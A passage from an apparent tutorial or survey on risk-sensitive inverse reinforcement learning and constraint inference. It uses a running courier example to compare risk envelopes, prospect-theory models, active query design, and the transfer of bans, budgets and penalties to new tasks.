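These conditions affect which changes to the courier's pay would be informative. Paying her a bonus of 5 on both roads, or doubling all the rewards, would not change her choice whether she has a coherent risk measure or obeys a ban, so the observer would learn nothing. If an accident day paid more than 6, the fast road would pay more than the safe one every day. If she still avoided it, no coherent risk measure could explain her choice, by monotonicity.

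Every coherent risk measure is also a worst case over a set of probability distributions:

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_q[Z].$$

The set 𝒫 is called the risk envelope. It contains only the true distribution for a risk-neutral person, and every distribution for someone who considers only the worst outcome. For the courier with a weight of 0.1, the chance of an accident ranges from 9% to 19% within the envelope. She acts as if it were 19%, which again gives 10 − 30 × 0.19 = 4.3. An observer who knows that the true chance is 10% can therefore describe her either as risk-averse or as pessimistic about accidents.

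This matters when people don't know the probabilities. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the envelope to explain the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn, whether a red or a black ball wins $100. No single estimate of the second urn's contents explains both choices, but someone whose envelope includes every possible mixture values the first urn at $50 and the second at nothing in either case.

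### Recovering an envelope from choices

Singh and colleagues first assume that the observer knows the costs and wants to find the envelope. Their method starts with all possible distributions and removes those that would have led the demonstrator to act differently.

Suppose the courier is driving behind a truck and chooses a gap of x car lengths. If the truck drives on, her cost is x², because she falls behind. If it brakes hard, her cost is (10 − x)². If she thinks the truck brakes with probability q, her average cost is lowest at x = 10q. The truck actually brakes 30% of the time, so a risk-neutral courier would keep 3 lengths, but this courier keeps 4.

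At 4 lengths her cost is 16 if the truck drives on and 36 if it brakes, an average of 16 + 20q. The gap of 4 is optimal at q = 0.4, where the average cost is 24. If her envelope included a higher chance of braking, she would have judged the risk to be above 24 and kept a longer gap. The observer can therefore rule out every distribution with q above 0.4. In general, Singh and colleagues get this bound from the KKT conditions by solving a linear program for each demonstration, and each demonstration removes part of the remaining set of distributions.

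The gap doesn't show whether the courier considers lower probabilities too, since only the highest one affected her choice. It doesn't show that she is risk-averse either. A risk-neutral courier who has to keep at least 4 lengths would do the same, and the method would wrongly estimate that she expects the truck to brake 40% of the time.

If the demonstrator minimizes a coherent risk, the method never removes a distribution that belongs to her envelope, so with little data it overstates her aversion to risk. The preference for small constraints in constraint inference has the opposite bias, because it allows whatever the data don't rule out. Singh and colleagues prove that, with strictly convex costs and unlimited optimal demonstrations covering a region of states, the recovered set predicts the demonstrator's actions exactly in that region. In a simulation with three possible disturbances,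 the set came close to the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations.

If the costs are also unknown, each condition contains products of a cost weight and a probability. Singh and colleagues replace each product with a new variable, which makes the conditions linear again. They then separate the weights from the probabilities by summing the rows and columns of the result. This step is approximate, but with 200 simulated demonstrations, the recovered weights clustered near the true ones.

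### Ten people behind an erratic driver

Singh and colleagues also ran a study in which ten participants used a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The participants knew about these maneuvers but not their probabilities. Each drove for about a minute to practice, a minute to provide data for fitting the model, and a minute to provide data for testing it.

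The linear program doesn't work well here because a driver plans a reaction to each possible maneuver, but the observer sees only her reaction to the one that happened. Singh and colleagues therefore described the envelope by an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each maneuver. They fitted these limits, together with weights on six cost features such as distance and jerkiness, by maximum likelihood. As in the maximum-entropy models, they assumed that drivers choose less risky actions exponentially more often. Unlike the linear program's estimate, theirs is not guaranteed to contain the true envelope.

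They compared the model with a risk-neutral version that used the true probabilities. Over 51 test segments of 1.5 seconds each, the risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten participants, reducing the error by 2.6% to 22.0%, with an average of 10.6%. Predictions of relative speed improved for nine of the ten, by up to 23.1%. The risk-sensitive model can always reproduce the risk-neutral one, so it must fit the training minute at least as well, but the improvement on a separate minute is evidence for the risk-sensitive model.

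The 22% improvement was for a participant who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. The fitted envelope put the chance of braking between 50% and 85%, well above the true 30%. The risk-neutral model did clearly better at four moments, all when the cars were far apart. When the cars were close, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted that the participant would brake, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the gap would shrink further. The two models were about equally good at predicting the driving of another participant, who stayed about three lengths behind.

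A third participant is harder to interpret. The envelope gave braking a very low probability and left a wide range for acceleration, yet this person often braked early, which Singh and colleagues attribute to uncertainty about the leader's acceleration. It isn't obvious why someone worried mainly about the leader speeding up would slow down, so the envelope may reflect something else, such as a habit.

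The early braker and the participant six lengths back show that leaving risk out of the model can make a rule look stricter or weaker than it is. One cost feature applies when the participant comes within about 2.5 meters of the leader, which is nearly a collision. The risk-neutral model gave this feature 2.5 times the weight that the risk-sensitive model did for the early braker, but only half the weight for the participant six lengths back.

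The study had no condition in which participants were required to keep a fixed distance, and it did not separately measure their attitudes to risk, for example by having them choose between lotteries. So we can't tell how many of the six car lengths came from fear of a collision and how many from a rule the participant had learned in driving lessons.

### Gains, losses and gradients

Coherent risk measures treat gains and losses alike, but people often don't. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, build on prospect theory, a model from behavioral economics in which people compare outcomes with a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. With the reference point at zero, an outcome y has the value

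$$v(y)=\begin{cases}k_+\,y^{\zeta_+} & y>0,\\ -k_-\,(-y)^{\zeta_-} & y\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The ratio k₋/k₊ measures loss aversion. The exponents ζ determine attitudes to risk. Values below 1 make a person risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, which is the usual finding in experiments with single decisions. An uncertain reward Y is worth the number z for which the average of v(Y − z) is zero, so z is also the point that separates gains from losses.

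The fast road either beats the safe one by 4 or falls short by 26. With both exponents equal to 1, the courier is therefore indifferent between them when 0.9 × 4 × k₊ = 0.1 × 26 × k₋. She avoids the fast road if she weights shortfalls more than about 1.4 times as heavily as gains. Once an accident day pays −1, the shortfall is only 7, and she keeps avoiding the fast road only if she weights shortfalls more than 5.1 times as heavily as gains. As before, a moderately loss-averse courier switches to the fast road, and an extremely loss-averse one keeps avoiding it, as a rule-follower would.

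Risk-seeking demonstrators cause the opposite error. If an accident day paid −40, the fast road would average 5, less than the safe road's 6. If a courier took the fast road anyway for the usual 10, an observer who assumes optimality would conclude that the safe road was off limits.

The observer in this model knows the rewards and looks for the parameters of v that make the recorded actions most probable. Changing a parameter changes the long-run value of every action. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that the slope of these values can be computed by repeating a simple update until it converges, much like the values themselves. The observer can therefore use ordinary gradient descent, although the problem isn't convex and the result can depend on the starting point. Ratliff and Mazumdar also flatten v slightly near the reference point, where the original is infinitely steep for exponents below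 1.

They tested the method on simulated agents in a grid world. After 1,000 trajectories, the learned policies differed from the true ones by less than 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trajectories. They also deliberately fitted the wrong model, an exponential function that represents the same attitude to risk everywhere, to an agent that followed prospect theory. The error was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the correct form. Even the wrong model reproduced the agent's most likely path, so matching the typical route is weak evidence that the inferred attitude to risk is correct. Another example used real ride-hailing prices and travel times from Washington, D.C., but the passengers were also simulated.

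### Choosing informative situations

An observer learns nothing new about risk from many recorded choices. If the courier had kept 5 lengths behind the truck, her cost would have been 25 whatever the truck did, so the observer could not have ruled out any distribution. Chen and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the driving game, the envelope inferred for one participant covered almost every possible distribution.

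Their remedy is for the robot to choose the disturbances. A robot car in front of a person, for example, can decide when to brake. The costs of a person's action under each disturbance determine the direction of the resulting cut through the envelope. The robot simulates the actions the person might take after each maneuver, calculates the directions of the cuts, and gives a higher probability to maneuvers that should produce cuts unlike those it already has. In one simulated run with three disturbances, the probabilities were 0.51, 0.31 and 0.17. The disturbance it then chose removed part of the envelope that the original method had not explored after 47 steps. Chen and colleagues report that their method converges faster and varies less between runs.

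Cheng and colleagues go further and let the observer set the probabilities of the outcomes. They start with a list of candidates, each a pair of a cost function and a risk measure, and assume the true pair is on the list. In each round the observer designs a situation, the person picks the action she thinks best, and the observer updates the weight on each candidate. A candidate loses weight according to its regret, which is how much worse the chosen action would be than the best one if that candidate were true. A single careless choice therefore lowers the weight of the true candidate without eliminating it.

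Suppose one courier puts a weight of 0.1 on the worst 10% of days and another puts a weight of 0.3 on them. If the chance of an accident is 10%, both refuse the fast road, and if it is 1%, both take it. At 5%, the courier with a weight of 0.1 values the fast road at 7.15 and takes it, while the one with a weight of 0.3 values it at 4.45 and doesn't. A single question about a 5% chance can therefore distinguish the two weights, which no number of questions about a 10% chance could do.

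Cheng and colleagues prove that the observer will eventually identify the true candidate even by designing the questions at random, and in their simulations the observer found it much faster with well-chosen questions. They have robo-advisers in mind, which ask investors about their tolerance for losses. However, if the courier is obeying a ban and the list of candidates contains only attitudes to risk, she will refuse the fast road even at an accident chance of 1%. Every candidate then has some regret, and the one with 0.3 has the least, so the observer will wrongly conclude that she is highly risk-averse.

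### Risk in constraint inference

The usual budget on average cost is risk-neutral. As Liu and colleagues note in their survey, it permits very costly events as long as they are rare enough.

Some maximum-entropy formulas treat the demonstrator as risk-seeking. The approximate one used in MESC-IRL multiplies the exponential of a trajectory's reward by the probability of the random events in it. For the fast road, this gives a total weight of 0.9e¹⁰ + 0.1e⁻²⁰, the same as for a road whose reward is always 9.89. The accident term adds almost nothing to the total, so the formula describes a risk-seeking courier. It predicts that she takes the safe road on only 2% of days, compared with 27% if she were risk-neutral. Each safe-road trip then looks like much stronger evidence of a ban than it is.

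Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier constraint inference methods often neglected uncertainty during training. Their method models both the average future cost and the spread caused by randomness in the environment.

Suppose the two cost patterns from earlier, which no budget on average cost can distinguish, belong to two routes. The first has a cost of 3 on 10% of trips, and the second has a cost of 1 on 30%. A courier who takes the second route and avoids the first may be limiting her average cost over the worst 10% of trips to 2. An observer who models only the overall average, with a budget of 0.3, has to raise the first route's learned cost above 3, say to 4, to explain why she avoids it. If the costly event then happens on only 7% of trips, the learned average falls to 0.28 and a robot using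 that model takes the route. The courier would still refuse it, because the average over the worst 10% of trips is 2.1.

An observer who models the spread of cost but still averages the reward would infer the same false ban on the fast road, because there the courier dislikes the spread of reward. The confidence level in the method of Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues doesn't help either, because it expresses the observer's uncertainty from having few demonstrations, not the courier's attitude to accidents.

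In *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification*, Xu and Liu train a policy to stay safe when the learner's model of the world is wrong. They represent the model's errors as an opponent who interferes with the learner. This resembles planning for the worst distribution in a risk envelope, but here the learner is the cautious one, so the method does not explain why the demonstrator avoided a road.

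Singh and colleagues' method comes close to estimating a risk measure and a constraint together. If one of its cost features marks a forbidden place, the weight on that feature is a penalty like those MESC-IRL learns, and the method fits it along with the envelope. The driving game included such a feature for crossing the edge of the road. The method can learn penalties this way but not budgets or hard bans, and someone has to list the suspected rules beforehand. In Cheng and colleagues' framework, the observer could likewise include a candidate who is risk-neutral but assigns a very high cost to being on the fast road.

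Such an estimate needs data from more than one situation. Let w be the weight on the worst 10% of days, λ a penalty on the fast road, and β = 1. When the reward on accident days is −20, a courier with w = 0.1 and no penalty takes the fast road on 15% of trips, and so does a risk-neutral courier with a penalty of 2.7. When that reward is −1, the first courier takes the fast road on 87% of trips and the second on 55%. The change in reward raises the log odds of taking the fast road by 1.9 + 17.1w, whatever the penalty, so the observer can work out w from the change in log odds and then λ from either share. If β is also unknown, varying the accident reward alone isn't enough, because the log odds are linear in that reward, and a slope and an intercept can't determine three unknowns. Varying the safe road's reward as well solves this, because each one-point increase lowers the log odds by exactly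 β.

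## Which further observations separate the explanations

Changing the reward on accident days helped to tell a risk-averse courier from one who obeys a ban, and changing rewards also helps when the record contains violations. Suppose a record lists 100 trips to one address, 25 through the square (worth 10) and 75 on the ring road (worth 6), with no names or dates. At least four explanations fit it equally well, and each leads to a different constraint. The comparison below is a calculation for the courier, not a published experiment, and it leaves out the back lane.

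### Four constraints from one record

All four explanations give the square a probability of 25%, so each has a log-likelihood of −56.2. The observer could recover any of these constraints:

- **A budget.** Each crossing costs 1, and the budget is 0.25 per trip. The courier is a perfect optimizer who uses all of it.
- **A hard rule with slips.** The square is forbidden, and a courier who accepts the ban breaks it by mistake on 25% of trips.
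- **A penalty.** Nothing is forbidden, but each crossing costs the courier λ, and she is Boltzmann-rational. Her odds of crossing are e^{β(4 − λ)}, which must equal 1/3, so λ = 4 + (ln 3)/β. At β = 0.5 this is about 6.2.
- **A mixed group.** The square is forbidden, but a quarter of the couriers ignore the ban and the rest always obey it.

Suppose roadworks then slow the ring road on half the days, cutting its value to 2. Crossing the square gains 8 on those days and still gains 4 on the others.

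A courier with a budget of 25 crossings in 100 trips makes them all on the 50 roadworks days, when crossing is worth more, and none on the other 50. A courier who slips does so at the same rate on both kinds of day. Under the penalty, the extra gain of 4 on a roadworks day multiplies the odds of crossing by e², or 7.4. That raises the odds from 1/3 to about 2.5, so the courier crosses on about 71% of roadworks days. In the mixed group, the same people always cross the square, and they make a quarter of the trips on both kinds of day.

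| Explanation | Constraint recovered | Square trips, gain of 8 | Square trips, gain of 4 | Assumptions behind the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | Average cost of at most 0.25 | 50% | 0% | She knows the gain before she leaves, and one budget covers both kinds of day |
| Hard rule with slips | Square forbidden | 25% | 25% | Mistakes don't depend on the gain |
| Penalty | 6.2 points per crossing | 71% | 25% | β stays at 0.5, and the penalty is the same every day |
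| Mixed group | Square forbidden, but a quarter ignore it | 25%, always the same people | 25%, always the same people | Rule-breakers always take the better route, and the others never slip |

The predictions depend on the assumptions in the last column. If a courier misses more turns when she is in a hurry, her slips can increase with the gain and look like the effect of a penalty. If she has a separate budget for each kind of day, she crosses on 25% of days of each kind, as a courier who slips would.

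Observing a day when the square is the worse route can separate those two. Suppose a market cuts the square's value to 4, so crossing it loses 2 points. Couriers with a budget and couriers who ignore the rule both stop crossing. Under the penalty, the share of trips through the square falls to 1.6%, but someone who misses the turn for the ring road still ends up there on 25% of trips.

### Stakes, names and tasks

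Another 100 trips under the original rewards, again with 25 through the square, would take all four log-likelihoods to −112.5. The extra data would cut the standard error of the 25% estimate from 4.3 to 3.1 percentage points, but would not help the observer choose between the explanations. Simulated data can't replace new trips either. The detours that Zhang and colleagues generate count as forbidden only because the method assumes that the demonstrator was optimal, which is one of the points in dispute.

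A few trips with different stakes are much more informative. Suppose the courier crosses the square on seven of ten roadworks days. That is 86 times as probable under the penalty as under slips, but only 2.3 times as probable under the penalty as under the budget. Ordinary days are better for separating the penalty from the budget. A single crossing on an ordinary day rules out a perfect optimizer with one budget, while ten ordinary days without a crossing have a probability of only 5.6% under either the penalty or slips.

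Observing choices at different stakes also helps to determine β. A penalty of 5.1 with β = 1 fits the original record as well as a penalty of 6.2 with β = 0.5. On roadworks days, however, the courier would cross 95% of the time if β = 1 and 71% of the time if β = 0.5.

The observer may not need an experiment, because an old, dated record may already include roadworks, urgent parcels and fuel price changes. The rule has to stay the same when the stakes change. If the town opens the square to vehicles during roadworks, extra crossings on those days are not evidence for or against a penalty. The observer also has to know how much each route is worth, since this test has a difficulty that Liu and colleagues describe for constraint inference in general: many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why methods usually assume a known reward.

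Observing a market day separates slips from a mixed group, and so does recording which courier made each trip, as in the fleet of twenty couriers. Raising the stakes doesn't separate them. Two trips per person can be enough. If three of ten couriers cross the square both times and the other seven never do, the record is about 480 times as probable if a quarter of couriers ignore the ban as it is if everyone slips on 25% of trips. A single courier who crosses once and takes the ring road once rules out the strict version of the mixed group, in which each courier either always crosses or never does.

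Varied tasks can rule out a fixed penalty even when the demonstrators are perfect optimizers. Suppose crossing the square gains the courier 4 on trips to one address and 8 on trips to another, and she has a separate budget of 0.25 for each address. She crosses on a quarter of her trips to each. A fixed penalty would have to be exactly 4 to explain her trips to the first address and exactly 8 to explain her trips to the second. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that when two optimal demonstrators obey the same budget but have different rewards, there may be no shared penalty that makes both of them optimal, even if the observer knows both rewards.

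### Choosing where the courier starts and finishes

Varied tasks also help to show where a forbidden area ends. If every recorded trip cuts past the northern corner of a pedestrian zone, the record shows nothing about its southern edge. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, from December 2025, presents an algorithm that asks for the missing trips by choosing where the demonstrator should start and finish. It assumes that she takes a short, smooth path and that the observer knows how the vehicle moves. Each round has five steps:

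1. **Find where the demonstrator touched the boundary.** The algorithm checks whether each point of a path could satisfy the KKT conditions if the unknown constraint played no part there. If not, the path must be touching the boundary at that point. The conditions also give the direction in which the forbidden area lies.
2. **Fit a map with uncertainty.** A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, estimates the boundary from these points. Its uncertainty is largest far from them.
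3. **Draw possible boundaries.** The algorithm samples several complete boundaries that are consistent with the data.
4. **Pick a target.** On each sampled boundary, it finds the point where the Gaussian process is least certain.
5. **Choose a start and a goal.** It places them on either side of the target, close enough that the best path between them should press against the boundary there.

For the courier, this could mean a delivery from just west of the zone's southern edge to just east of it. The shortest legal path would follow that edge and reveal its position. The best start and end points depend on whether the forbidden area bulges outward or curves inward at the target. Because that shape is unknown, the algorithm tries one pair of points for each case.

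The researchers compared this with choosing the starts and goals at random. The table shows the share of sampled points each method correctly classified as allowed or forbidden, for some of their simulated vehicles. Three of the obstacles had curved or irregular shapes and were tested with a unicycle, a simple vehicle that drives forward and turns.

| Vehicle and obstacle | Chosen starts and goals | Random starts and goals |
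| --- | --- | --- |
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |
| Point moving in three dimensions | 99.14% | 97.24% |

For the quadcopter, the error rate fell from 5.8% to 0.8%. Random starts and goals already gave high scores because most points lie well inside or outside the obstacle and are easy to classify. In the unicycle tests, the main improvement was near the boundary. For one obstacle and a point moving in a plane, accuracy rose only from 96.92% to 97.62%. The researchers also report more accurate results for a seven-jointed robot arm, in simulation and in hardware, but give no percentages because its seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

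These results depend on demonstrators being at least locally optimal. In the simulations, an optimization program produced the demonstrations. A person who swerves for no reason creates a bend that the KKT conditions can't explain, and the algorithm could misclassify it as contact with a boundary. Someone who always keeps a meter away from the pedestrian zone would make it look a meter wider on every side, however many trips the algorithm requested.

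Choosing trips near an unknown boundary could also mean asking a courier to begin in a forbidden street. The algorithm accepts most starts and goals if it estimates at least a 55% chance that they are allowed, and for one type of start the threshold is 30%. Such a request matters little in simulation, but a person would have to be free to refuse.

The algorithm searches for the position of a limit and assumes that the limit is hard. To choose trips that separate a ban from a budget or a penalty, the observer would need a probability for each explanation. Bayesian methods provide such probabilities, and *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning* suggests using them for active learning. Papadimitriou and Brown suggest choosing queries according to how serious each constraint is, but leave this to future work. In the courier's case, such a method would select trips on roadworks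 days and market days, when the explanations' predictions differ most.

### Too tight or too loose

The accuracy figures in the table give equal weight to two kinds of error. A constraint can be too tight, forbidding something the true rule allows, or too loose, allowing something the true rule forbids. Both errors may be harmless in the original task, where a robot can follow the demonstrators' usual routes. They may matter in a new task, which can involve places or stakes that the demonstrations didn't cover.

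Suppose a robot courier is given one of the constraints inferred from the 100 trips and then works through the mixture of roadworks days and ordinary days. Unlike the person, it always picks the best route its constraint permits. The table shows the average result when the constraint is wrong.

| True rule | Robot obeys a ban | Robot obeys a budget of 0.25 | Robot obeys a penalty of 6.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
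| Ban | Correct | Breaks the ban on 25% of trips | Breaks the ban on 50% of trips |
| Budget of 0.25 | Loses 2 points per trip | Correct | Uses twice the budget |
| Penalty of 6.2 | Loses 0.9 points per trip | Loses 0.45 points per trip | Correct |

Constraints that are too tight lose at most 2 points per trip, while those that are too loose put a vehicle among pedestrians or exceed the budget. The penalty is the most dangerous wrong explanation here. It kept the robot out of the square completely at the original stakes, so a test on the old task would not have revealed the problem.

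Whether tight errors are preferable depends on how much harm breaking a ban does and how much the robot gains by taking the risk. Suppose that breaking a real ban does harm worth 100 points. The robot should then avoid the square if the probability of a ban is above 4% on an ordinary day, when the gain is 4 points, above 8% on a roadworks day, when it is 8, and above 40% for an urgent delivery that gains 40. An observer who hands over only a map of allowed and forbidden streets has already chosen a threshold, for tasks they may not have foreseen. If they hand over the probabilities instead, whoever sets the next task can choose the threshold.

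Lindner and colleagues avoid loose errors by limiting the robot to mixtures of what the demonstrators did. Since the costs are averages, any mixture of safe policies is also safe. If one courier crosses the square on a quarter of her trips and another always takes the ring road, the robot can cross the square on anywhere from 0 to 25% of its trips. It can't use the back lane, even if that is harmless. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions, because for any policy that isn't such a mixture, some constraints fit the demonstrations but forbid that policy.

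They tested this on a simulated road junction. The demonstrations showed cars turning left and right, and the new task was to go straight on. Whenever their method found a policy within the inferred limits, that policy was safe. When it found none, the car used a default controller that stopped before the junction and earned no reward. With about 200 demonstrations, the method reached high rewards. The alternative methods learned a reward penalty. Their cars earned decent rewards and usually avoided crashes, which also lowered the reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances where these conflicted with the reward. They broke the rules substantially more often in the new task, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

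Stopping was a safe fallback at that junction, but it would not be on a highway or with urgent medicine on board. A constraint so tight that it leaves no acceptable option can therefore be dangerous as well as inefficient. Anwar and colleagues found that a poor constraint can also lead to less reward than no constraint. They learned a constraint from the four-legged Ant robot and transferred it to a simple robot rewarded for moving in a circle, and to an Ant with two legs disabled. With their constraint, both robots reached expert level. With constraints from two other methods, the robots got less reward than robots that ignored the constraint.

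A constraint also needs a cost limit in every new task. Kim and colleagues point out in their work on multi-task demonstrations that this limit can't be inferred from behavior if no demonstrator has tried the task. They set it to zero and assume that some policy can always meet it. Under that limit, a courier whose budget of 0.25 came from deliveries to one address would have to stop crossing the square when delivering to the next, which is safe but strict.

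The direction of the error depends on the demonstrator's vehicle, because the inferred constraint tends to include places from which that vehicle can't avoid an accident. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, a more agile vehicle that inherits the constraint would keep away from places it could use safely, and might find no permitted route at all. Transfer from a very agile vehicle to a slower one avoids this loss. The agile demonstrator only has to avoid the accident itself, so the inferred constraint covers little more than that, and the slower vehicle can work out the extra room it needs when it plans. If the observer can choose who demonstrates, a more agile vehicle is therefore a better source, such as a van rather than a truck. This argument is theoretical. The paper's experiments compared the constraints learned from an agile and a sluggish simulated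 car, but didn't train either car on the other's constraint.
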